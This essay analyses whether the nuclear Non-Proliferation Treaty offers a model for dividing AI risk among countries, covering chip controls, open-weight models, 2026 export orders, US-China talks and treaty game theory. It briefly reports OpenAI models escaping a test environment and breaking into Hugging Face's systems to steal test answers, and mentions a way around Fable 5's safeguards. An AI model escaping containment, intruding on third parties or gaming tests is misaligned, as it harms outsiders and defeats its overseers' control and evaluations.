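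They are largely right on the last point. Even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a country has one. AI has no such threshold yet. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points since January. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and nobody can say where in that range a model becomes dangerous.

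Negotiators could still choose a number, as MIRI does. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and drivers mostly understand them. The bigger problem is that the number would go out of date, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2028 will probably be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today. MIRI would therefore restrict research into better methods and let a technical body revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. This avoids the need to win the latecomers' consent for every revision, but it does so by giving them no say in the revisions.

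Civilian and harmful uses are even harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations without having a bomb, although India's first device shows that civilian and military uses were never fully separate. The same AI model may help a company fix its software and help a criminal attack it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A ban on models with this ability would also deprive programmers of a useful tool.

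Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether countries can benefit from AI without receiving the technology or its riskiest inputs. For many purposes they can, by sending questions to a model in someone else's data centre, where the operator can refuse dangerous requests. This works better than anything available for uranium enrichment, because a host country controls an enrichment plant once it is built. But a government might not want to send its tax records or military plans to an American data centre, and its companies would depend on whoever ran the service.

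### Scarce chips and models that anyone can copy

AI most resembles nuclear technology in the supply of its main physical input, advanced chips. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats the parallel as genuine because both chips and nuclear material are expensive, countable and usable for good or ill.

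Belfield adds that a country can't hoard chips for long, because each generation soon falls behind the next. Uranium doesn't become outdated in this way. If a state left an AI agreement with a stockpile of chips, its advantage would shrink if chipmakers kept improving their products and refused to sell to it. The advantage would shrink more slowly under MIRI's proposal, which restricts research into better chips.

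Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, and that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. These points are true, but supplying the biggest training runs would require smuggling on a very large scale. Chip controls can probably slow a latecomer for some years, about as much as nuclear export controls slowed India.

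The bigger problem is that a finished model is a file. Access to chips limits who can train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on far less hardware than training requires. Nuclear technology has no real equivalent, because a bomb can't be copied like a file.

Several groups have measured how quickly freely available models follow the best closed ones:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026.
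- The British government's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. It found a lag of a few months in cyber and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
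- *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The difference between public and private test scores suggests that some open models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers prepared them for questions they could see. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap is larger than these figures. But even ten months is very short compared with the nuclear case, where China tested a bomb 19 years after the United States and India 29 years after. MIRI's agreement would have a review conference every three years, which is long enough for open-weight models to close a ten-month gap three times.

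Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. The two countries' lead over everyone else may be about two years if latecomers have to train their own models, but only a few months if somebody keeps releasing near-frontier models for free. Chinese companies currently release the best free models.

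An AI allowance that reserved dangerous capabilities for the United States and China would thus need to stop their companies from publishing models that have them. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer think AI's offensive cyber capabilities can be confined to benign users. If they can't be, it is already too late to ration those capabilities by country, but it may not be too late for more dangerous ones that no open model has yet.

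### Private companies and hidden cheating

Every nuclear arsenal has belonged to a government, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. These companies make money when many people use their products, so unlike weapons laboratories, they have a commercial reason to oppose limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect pressure on a non-proliferation agreement from the countries it excludes and from firms that want to sell to them. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. A long period without an AI disaster could similarly make limits look like an unnecessary burden.

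Belfield argues that governments could concentrate on the five to ten largest AI developers, because nobody else can afford the biggest training runs. He thinks a basic international register of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies. Private ownership makes an agreement harder but doesn't rule it out, since governments already regulate banks and drug makers as large as these developers. An agreement would be much harder to enforce if it also depended on small developers complying.

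Some cheating can be detected. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Satellites can find such a site, and inspectors could compare the chips inside with the register. According to Hatz, Baker (2023) concluded from the history of nuclear inspections that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is in nuclear arms control, if negotiators prepared the methods in advance and focused on hardware.

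Sceptics doubt that the great powers would admit inspectors. A visitor to a civilian reactor learns little about a country's secrets, but a data centre may hold company plans or intercepted messages. China would want to check that American intelligence agencies were not training forbidden models, but those agencies would hardly let Chinese inspectors look. Supporters of a treaty reply that neutral inspectors and cryptographic methods could confirm what chips are doing without revealing much more. Some of these methods are promising, but no government has relied on them for anything this important.

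Smaller violations would be much harder to detect. MIRI would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Inspectors could plausibly watch a few dozen giant sites, but a cluster this small could fit in an ordinary office. A thief who copied a model would leave the original in place, and a researcher who found a better training method might only need to remember it.

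The nuclear record is also less reassuring than the NPT's survival suggests, since members such as Iraq hid violations for years. Inspectors could usually give a country enough confidence to believe that its neighbours had no bomb, and an AI agreement would have to provide the same confidence about rivals' data centres.

### What the leaders would give up

The nuclear-weapon states gave up little under the NPT, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is why non-proliferation is easier to set up than other international controls. They looked for a clear example of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute, and found none. They don't count the ban on biological weapons, because the powers that gave up biological weapons had nuclear weapons, which were more useful.

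Belfield's and O'Keefe's proposals and NPT+ would all let the leading countries continue developing AI under rules they would mostly write. That makes agreement more likely but leaves most of the danger in place. Each new owner of nuclear weapons adds a decision-maker who might start a war, whereas an AI catastrophe may come from an accident at the most advanced laboratory, regardless of who else has the technology. In the 40/40/20 example, the incumbents create 80% of the permitted risk, so a treaty that copied the NPT closely would restrict only the other 20% and rely on the incumbents to limit the rest voluntarily.

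MIRI's proposal and the 40/40/20 split would limit the leading AI powers more than the NPT limited the five nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty is weak evidence that the leaders could be persuaded to accept either one. The strongest reply is that the leaders would accept limits to protect themselves. If a superintelligence might kill Americans and Chinese alike, each government benefits if the other stops developing it and if smaller powers never start. The five nuclear-weapon states had no need to fear their own bombs in this way.

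The reply works only if the governments believe it. A government that thinks the danger is 1 in 1,000 and the reward is world leadership may prefer to take the risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that signatories would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk that leading figures in both countries signed. But those scientists and executives did not commit their governments to anything by signing, and several works in Hatz's review observe that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce a consensus.

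A useful test from Emery-Xu and colleagues is whether the temptation to take risks falls as the technology improves. It did with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another thousand warheads added little, and the two countries could agree on limits. AI might follow the same course if developers learned to build safe systems that did nearly everything their owners wanted. There is little sign of this yet, since each new generation of models still brings customers and influence to its developer.

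The superpowers also worked together to enforce the NPT, even during the Cold War. A brief from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that nuclear co-operation among the great powers has broken down in recent years, although it remains in their interest. An AI agreement would need the United States and China to start working together while they are struggling to maintain older arrangements.

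### Room for failure

The NPT has survived even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses nuclear inspections as a model for AI, notes that the system also survived North Korea's withdrawal and two decades of dispute over Iran, though it often identified violations without correcting them. Uncorrected violations were tolerable because an additional nuclear power usually changes the balance of power less than the first did, and because other countries' weapons deter it.

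Whether failures of an AI agreement would be tolerable depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to end civilisation, one failure would be a disaster even alongside nine successes, and the NPT's record would be far too poor. If the danger grows more gradually, small violations matter less, since under the 40/40/20 split one small country taking ten times its share would add only about 1% to the world's risk.

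A limit above zero also makes cheating less rewarding. A hundred hidden warheads would have changed little when the United States and Russia each had 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but would have been decisive if both had none. For the same reason, a secret AI project would gain a bigger lead under a near-total ban like MIRI's than under an allowance that let the incumbents keep fairly advanced systems. Undetected cheating would therefore matter less under the allowance, but the allowance would also permit more danger from the start.

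Open release is the kind of failure that would most damage an AI agreement. North Korea's bomb did not give anyone else a bomb, but once a company publishes a model, no one can recall the copies or make users keep its safety features. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that testers gave it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes graded penalties, from compulsory repairs and closer monitoring to restricted access to infrastructure. These could work well against a careless developer, but they would come too late for a model that was already public.

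| Condition that helped the NPT | AI in late 2026 | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line between having and not having | Capability grows by degrees; a limit on training is possible but soon goes out of date | No |
| Civilian use separable from the weapon | One model can serve both; remote access helps | Mostly not |
| Few suppliers of a scarce input | Very few chipmakers, but trained models are easy to copy | Yes for training, no for use |
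| State control of the technology | Private companies lead, though only a handful can afford the largest projects | Partly |
| Visible cheating | Giant data centres are easy to find; stolen models, small clusters and new methods are not | Partly |
| Leaders who give up little | True if the agreement restricts only the others; false if it caps total risk | Depends on the design |
| Tolerance for a few failures | Possible for small excesses, but not for the release of a catastrophic model | Depends on the danger |

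### What the comparison can't prove

Adding up the last column doesn't give a probability, because there has been only one NPT and nobody knows how much each condition mattered to it. Zaidi and Dafoe raise the same problem about learning from the Baruch Plan. Scholars also chose the conditions after seeing that the NPT had lasted. If it had collapsed in 1995, they might have listed the same features as reasons for its failure. They might have argued, for example, that leaders who gave up so little were bound to lose everyone else's support.

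Other precedents could lead to a different conclusion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sees useful parallels in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls ingredients that ordinary companies make and sell and applies the same ban to all its members. Someone who starts from that treaty will worry less about private ownership and may not think an AI agreement needs a privileged class. Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as civil aviation, where governments set common safety standards for a technology that everyone may use. That seems sensible for most AI, but less so for a system that could cause a global catastrophe in one accident.

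Governments also created some of the NPT's helpful conditions only after signing it. The main nuclear exporters organised themselves after India's 1974 test alarmed them, and the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, some thirteen years after it was founded. So AI might later meet a condition it fails today, if governments worked on it. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build. Open-weight models are now roughly four to ten months behind the best closed ones, so governments would probably have to restrict the release of the most dangerous models long before the rest of the system was ready.

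## How governments and AI companies have acted on unequal access in 2026

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to cut foreigners off from two AI models. It acted alone, against an American company and under no treaty. Countries have not yet agreed on how to divide AI risk between them, but this episode and the months after it provide some early evidence of how governments behave when a few of them control the strongest systems.

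### The June export order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, its new public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable one, for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

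The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that this standard would halt almost every new release if officials applied it to the whole industry. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

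According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, this was the first time that export controls had been enforced to limit access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list, but President Trump removed them when he returned to office. Until June, nearly all export controls on AI had concerned chips.

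The government eased its controls in two steps. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could release Mythos 5 to a limited group. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use the model. The German broadcaster DW describes the group as a small number of American cybersecurity firms. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments, and that Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July.

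For four days, only a short list of organisations could use Mythos 5. The NPT's 1967 cutoff was arbitrary, but any government could tell whether it met it. In June 2026, foreign governments had no test they could pass to get onto the list. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the original ban even covered cyber defenders from America's international partners, the people with perhaps the best claim to a model that finds security flaws.

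The order targeted one company, but officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarized the lesson for foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

### India asks to be let in

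Five days after the American order, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke about the most advanced AI models and their uses in cybersecurity at the G7 summit in Évian, which India attended as a guest. "Democratic nations should have access to such AI models", he said, so that they could protect their critical information infrastructure. Two of the most advanced models were switched off at the time, but the order may not have prompted his remark, since the English text on PMIndia, the prime minister's official website, does not mention the order.

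Modi was asking for less than equality. A rule that gave democracies access would admit India and exclude China, so it would still divide countries into two classes. In 1967 India's delegate Trivedi had wanted one rule for all countries. Modi's speech partly echoed that position, since he also asked that AI's benefits reach every country in the Global South and recommended civil aviation and shipping as models, saying that common global rules in those fields had helped all countries.

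India had already moved closer to the United States. In February it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, whose declaration supports wide access to AI through voluntary measures. The same month it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. India had spent decades outside the nuclear exporters' group, but it joined this one within months of its launch in December 2025. The June order still applied to Indians because it covered every foreign national, regardless of what their government had signed.

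Other governments also remained willing to work with the United States on AI. The State Department held a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere. Ten partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, bringing the total to 24 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement calling for "trusted collaboration" and fair competition in AI (reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*).

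Signing the Pax Silica declaration does not show that these governments cared more about American chips than about American high-handedness, though they may have. Most of them had probably decided to sign before 12 June, and the declaration is non-binding, so it committed them to very little. Washington was also offering wider access to advanced models at the time. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Lutnick led meetings on the subject alongside the G7.

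### The November chip rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use hardware they could not import. Under the new rule, chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need an American licence. The rule's effective date is 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

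The rule also applies to companies in countries that had no part in writing it. For example, the owner of a data centre in Malaysia may now need permission from the US government to serve a Chinese customer.

Article III of the NPT also makes trade conditional, but a buyer can meet its condition by accepting inspections. Chinese companies cannot qualify that way under the November rule. The rule is closer to what the nuclear exporters did after 1974, when they decided among themselves what to sell and to whom, although in this case one government made the decision alone.

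China seems to be preparing to do without American chips. In May the United States cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip, according to Lawder, a Reuters reporter. By November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saw "a paucity of orders" and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. He added that China was probably many years behind, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent was defending the administration's policy, and Chinese buyers may have had other reasons. If he is right about the motive, chip controls are reducing China's dependence on American chips, and the controls only work while China depends on them.

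This would cause trouble for a 40/40/20 split of permitted AI risk. The split treats China as an equal incumbent, whereas American chip policy treats it as a latecomer to hold back. China would hardly be satisfied with permission to create 40% of the risk if it could not buy the chips to use it. Either China would have to accept a right it mostly could not use until its own chips improved, or the United States would have to relax its controls. In early December Congress was instead considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to the Washington Sun.

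### China's offer and the United Nations

China has been building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to co-operate more closely on innovation, tentatively based in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. Even if these were split equally among only the 29 signatories, each would get about 34 a year, which is useful but won't produce a leading AI developer.

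The United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 member states. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system and for guaranteed access for developing countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The meeting could not make binding decisions, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more, in New York in May 2027.

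A scientific panel told the Geneva meeting that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. If negotiators divided permitted risk in proportion to computing power, the United States would get about 75%, China 15% and the other 191 countries 10%, instead of the 40/40/20 split in the example. China would probably see a share one-fifth the size of the American one as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Equal shares for the two countries would therefore be a large political concession by the United States, and nothing it did in 2026 suggests that it would make one.

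The panel also argued that the divide between countries comes from unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to the finished technology. A country's officials could have access to every American model and still have no say in what the next one does.

### Atoms for Peace again

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, compares the American offer on AI with Eisenhower's 1953 programme of nuclear assistance. It argues that under that programme the United States decided who could have knowledge and who would lose it for disobeying. Pakistan learned this through the Symington and Pressler amendments, American laws that penalised it over its nuclear work. "Expertise was never really shared. It was leased", the essay says, and it argues that the June order showed universities and hospitals abroad that AI comes on the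 same terms.

The writer has a point about American policy, which is openly selective. At the New Delhi summit in February, the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected multilateral governance in favour of deals with one country at a time. The essay is less critical of China, although China also wants influence when it offers training. It is one magazine article and is weak evidence of what Pakistan's government would do.

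The comparison with Atoms for Peace probably understates how dependent an AI customer is. A buyer whose supplier stopped delivering reactor fuel still had the reactor and engineers who could run it, and could look for fuel elsewhere. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within about a day. But AI customers also have an alternative that reactor buyers lacked. A hospital that fears another such order can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where no government can switch it off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The June order therefore gave cautious foreign customers a reason to choose the kind of model that would be hardest to control under an AI agreement.

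The two leading AI powers are also moving to limit the use of each other's models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because, they say, security flaws allow American surveillance. American authorities are moving towards stopping government agencies and companies from using Chinese models.

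### Wanting the technology and fearing it

Complaints about access and complaints about danger need different remedies, although speakers often treat them as one. In June, India complained that it might not be able to use the strongest models. A country could instead complain that American and Chinese laboratories were exposing it to a risk of catastrophe it had no part in choosing.

Governments outside the top two have talked mostly about access. The organisers of the Geneva dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments may still care about safety, since the ranking shows only their top priority. A ministry with few computers or trained staff may well think it needs both before it can do anything about safety.

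Complaints about danger have come more from the two leaders, each about the other's models. Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Some of the starkest warnings have come from inside the companies. In September a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Spread evenly over the decade, this is about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the limit in the 40/40/20 example. If other governments believed the figure, they would probably object to the danger at least as loudly as they ask for the models.

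Risks taken by AI developers have already affected outsiders on a small scale. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear this risk. It contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police several days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible.

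Modi's argument combines the two complaints. He wanted access partly for protection, because powerful models can find flaws in a country's networks and defenders need to find them first. A larger share of permitted risk would not meet this need, because it would let Indian developers build dangerous systems, while India had asked to use American ones. For latecomers like India, guaranteed service might therefore be worth more than a few extra percentage points of permitted risk.

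Such a guarantee would be hard to write. Negotiators could require an incumbent to give, say, six months' notice before cutting off another member. But they would need an exception for emergencies, and the American government believed it faced a security emergency on 12 June.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The NPT began with a deal between two rivals who both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

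| Meeting | Announced on AI | Commitment to keep models from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An intergovernmental dialogue; by Bessent's account, also a protocol on keeping the strongest models from criminals and terrorists | None |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to take part in major military decisions that use AI | None |

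The protocol that Bessent described in May comes closest to Article I of the NPT, the promise not to pass nuclear weapons on. It was to consist of best practices for stopping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Countries can easily agree to act against terrorists and criminals, but such a protocol would leave China free to supply such models to Brazil or Pakistan. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and said the two countries should work together on AI development and governance, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

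Speaking about the talks, Bessent told CNBC that he didn't think China would be discussing AI if it were ahead, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", as Lawder reports. The superpowers handled the NPT similarly, agreeing on the main articles between themselves before showing them to other countries. But in 1967 the Soviet Union had its own draft and roughly equal power. China now has its own organisation in Shanghai and no obvious reason to adopt American values.

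The September summit produced two standing arrangements between the United States and China, a dialogue on superintelligence and an AI incident channel. Both governments confirmed the channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House didn't define an incident. Kratsios then wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. An AI allowance would need a body of states to set a total and divide it, so the United States currently opposes the institution that would grant it one of the two largest shares.

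Some experts think the United States and China are right to set modest goals for their AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices instead of seeking an arms-control deal, and that they leave export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They note that an earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, stalled. This narrower agenda would make the talks more likely to survive, but a non-proliferation agreement for AI would have to settle the subjects it leaves out.

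The November military agreement is the most substantial of the three on paper. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect it, which may be true, because neither gives up any capability by keeping a human involved. Neither government has described how the other could verify its compliance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in September that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The two governments are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

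### The companies propose limits

The developers have gone further than their governments. In June Anthropic argued in published research that its models were already writing most of its code, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing this process if it kept accelerating. On 28 July staff from the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,200 of them had signed by the next day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

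In September two of the companies slowed down without waiting for the tools. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was scaling back development too. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. On 30 November OpenAI proposed common capability limits, and on 4 December Anthropic responded by offering shared measurements.

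None of these proposals contains national shares, so the larger rights under each have to be worked out from how it would operate.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would gain the larger rights |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Build tools for verifying and co-ordinating a slowdown | Undecided, though the United States would have an early say in the tools |
| Company slowdowns, September | Anthropic and OpenAI slow their own work | Nobody; rivals who carry on gain ground |
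| OpenAI's limits, November | Hold every laboratory at a common limit until it has good enough safeguards | Formally nobody; in practice, whoever meets the safeguards first |
| Anthropic's reply, December | Share better measures of capability | Nobody yet, since measures alone permit and forbid nothing |

Critics have long suspected that AI companies want rules that will keep smaller competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that hurts start-ups. Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. The signatories of the July statement also answer that a slowdown would bind the leaders first. Nolan explains that no laboratory can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want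 a neutral party to hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

Whether a common limit protects the leading companies depends on how a company gets past it. Suppose two companies have reached the limit and a third is six months behind. If the leaders stop there, the third catches up in six months and they lose their advantage. If each company may instead continue once it shows that it can monitor its models, the leaders will probably pass first and restore their lead, because they will have had six months longer to prepare and have more safety researchers. They could then do the same at the next limit. Critics would have fewer objections if all the companies could move on together, or if the leaders had to share the safety methods they used to pass.

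The July statement and OpenAI's limits would restrict the best products of the companies proposing them, whereas the NPT, drafted by the United States and the Soviet Union, mainly restricted other states. This makes the companies more believable than Goldschmidt's nuclear club, but they still don't represent anyone else. A laboratory in India or Brazil would be under the same limit as OpenAI without having helped to set it, and its government would still have no vote.

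### Cheap signatures

So far governments have had to give up very little. A state could join Pax Silica, sign up to China's organisation and attend the Geneva dialogue without letting an inspector into a data centre or cancelling a training run. An AI agreement would require both. Companies, which can't sign treaties, came closest to making a real sacrifice in these months when some of them announced slowdowns.

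The speeches may not give the governments' full reasons, just as India's diplomats in Geneva in 1967 did not give all of New Delhi's reasons for staying out of the treaty. Modi may have asked for access because India needs it, because he was about to bargain with Lutnick, or because an appeal on behalf of the Global South is popular in India. American policy is no easier to extrapolate, since the administration imposed and lifted its most drastic measure within 18 days.

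Governments' purchases may be better evidence of how they view unequal access than the agreements they sign. If ministries and hospitals in countries friendly to the United States start replacing American models with ones they can run themselves, they will be paying to reduce their dependence, and it will be harder to persuade those countries to accept a small share of permitted risk under an American-led agreement.

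## Formal models of unequal treaties, applied to an AI risk allowance

The events of 2026 cover too few months to show whether other countries would tolerate an unequal AI agreement for years. Game theory is another way to study the question. A modeller assigns a value to everything a government could gain or lose, assumes that each government does what serves it best, and works out who joins, who stays out and who leaves. Most of the values are guesses, so the models are better at showing which conditions matter than at forecasting. Political scientists have built several such models of the NPT and compared the results with what happened.

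### Coercing a few while most comply

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the NPT could work only if it was both a grand bargain that most states accept willingly and a cartel that the superpowers impose. Other scholars see it as one or the other.

The players in the model are the two superpowers and all the other states. Most of the other states would rather that neither they nor their neighbours had nuclear weapons than that everybody did, so they will abstain if they expect their neighbours to. A few want the bomb regardless. Each superpower chooses whether to take on the burden of coercing those few, and may be tempted to let its own clients arm.

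If neither superpower acts, the determined states build bombs, and their neighbours no longer have a reason to abstain. If only one acts, it bears the whole burden while the other's clients build bombs. The superpowers must therefore act together, which is feasible because so few states need coercing. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers partly hid their cooperation and it left some other states worse off.

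They found support for the theory in the treaty's negotiation and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Coe and Vaynman think the two superpowers changed their minds in the 1960s because France and China, once armed, had become troublesome allies. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). He thinks the superpowers' new vulnerability to each other and Soviet fear of a German bomb mattered more. He also cites research showing that Moscow refrained from criticising India's 1974 test, partly because an Indian bomb might help to balance China. As the American waiver of 2008 also shows, both enforcers were lenient towards India when it was useful to them.

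Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that the model has two superpowers and asks what happens when there is only one. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues that holdouts could evade pressure during the Cold War, but that once the United States had no rival, it could enforce the rules more vigorously and entrench a regime that many considered unjust. If so, a country that is strong enough doesn't need to collude with another. With AI, neither the United States nor China seems strong enough to police the other's partners alone.

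### Why some states get a side deal

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, asks how a cartel of nuclear powers would treat states that differ in how much they want a bomb. He treats the cartel as a single player and puts the other states into pairs of rivals. Building a bomb costs a state *c*. Having a bomb when its rival doesn't is worth *z*, so the owner gains *z* − *c* and the rival loses *z*. If both build, each loses *c*, and if neither does, each gets zero.

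The cartel moves first. It offers each state a reward *a* for joining, a penalty *d* for refusing, and a penalty *s* for joining and then getting caught cheating. Each state then accepts or refuses, and those that accept decide whether to cheat. A cheat escapes detection with probability *q*. A state will join if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

and it will keep its word if

*a* + *s* ≥ (*z* − *c*) / (1 − *q*)

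Suppose a bomb is worth 5 and costs 2, and the penalty for refusing is 1. The cartel must then offer a reward of at least 2. If half of cheats escape, it must also threaten cheats with a penalty of 4. If three quarters escape, that penalty must be 10. If the penalty for refusing rises to 2, the cartel can cut the reward to 1. But when half of cheats escape, it must then raise the penalty for cheating from 4 to 5, because cheats would forfeit a smaller reward.

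The cartel must also choose between one treaty for everybody and separate deals. A treaty offers all its members the same terms, so it overpays those that would have signed for less. Separate deals avoid this but take more negotiating. If five states need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each negotiation costs 2, a single treaty for all five costs 27 and five separate deals cost 25. The total falls to 24 if the cartel uses a treaty that pays 3 each to the three states that need the least, and makes separate deals with the other two. If the cartel values each signature at only 6.5, it will leave out the state that needs 5, since that deal would cost 7, and may punish that state for staying out.

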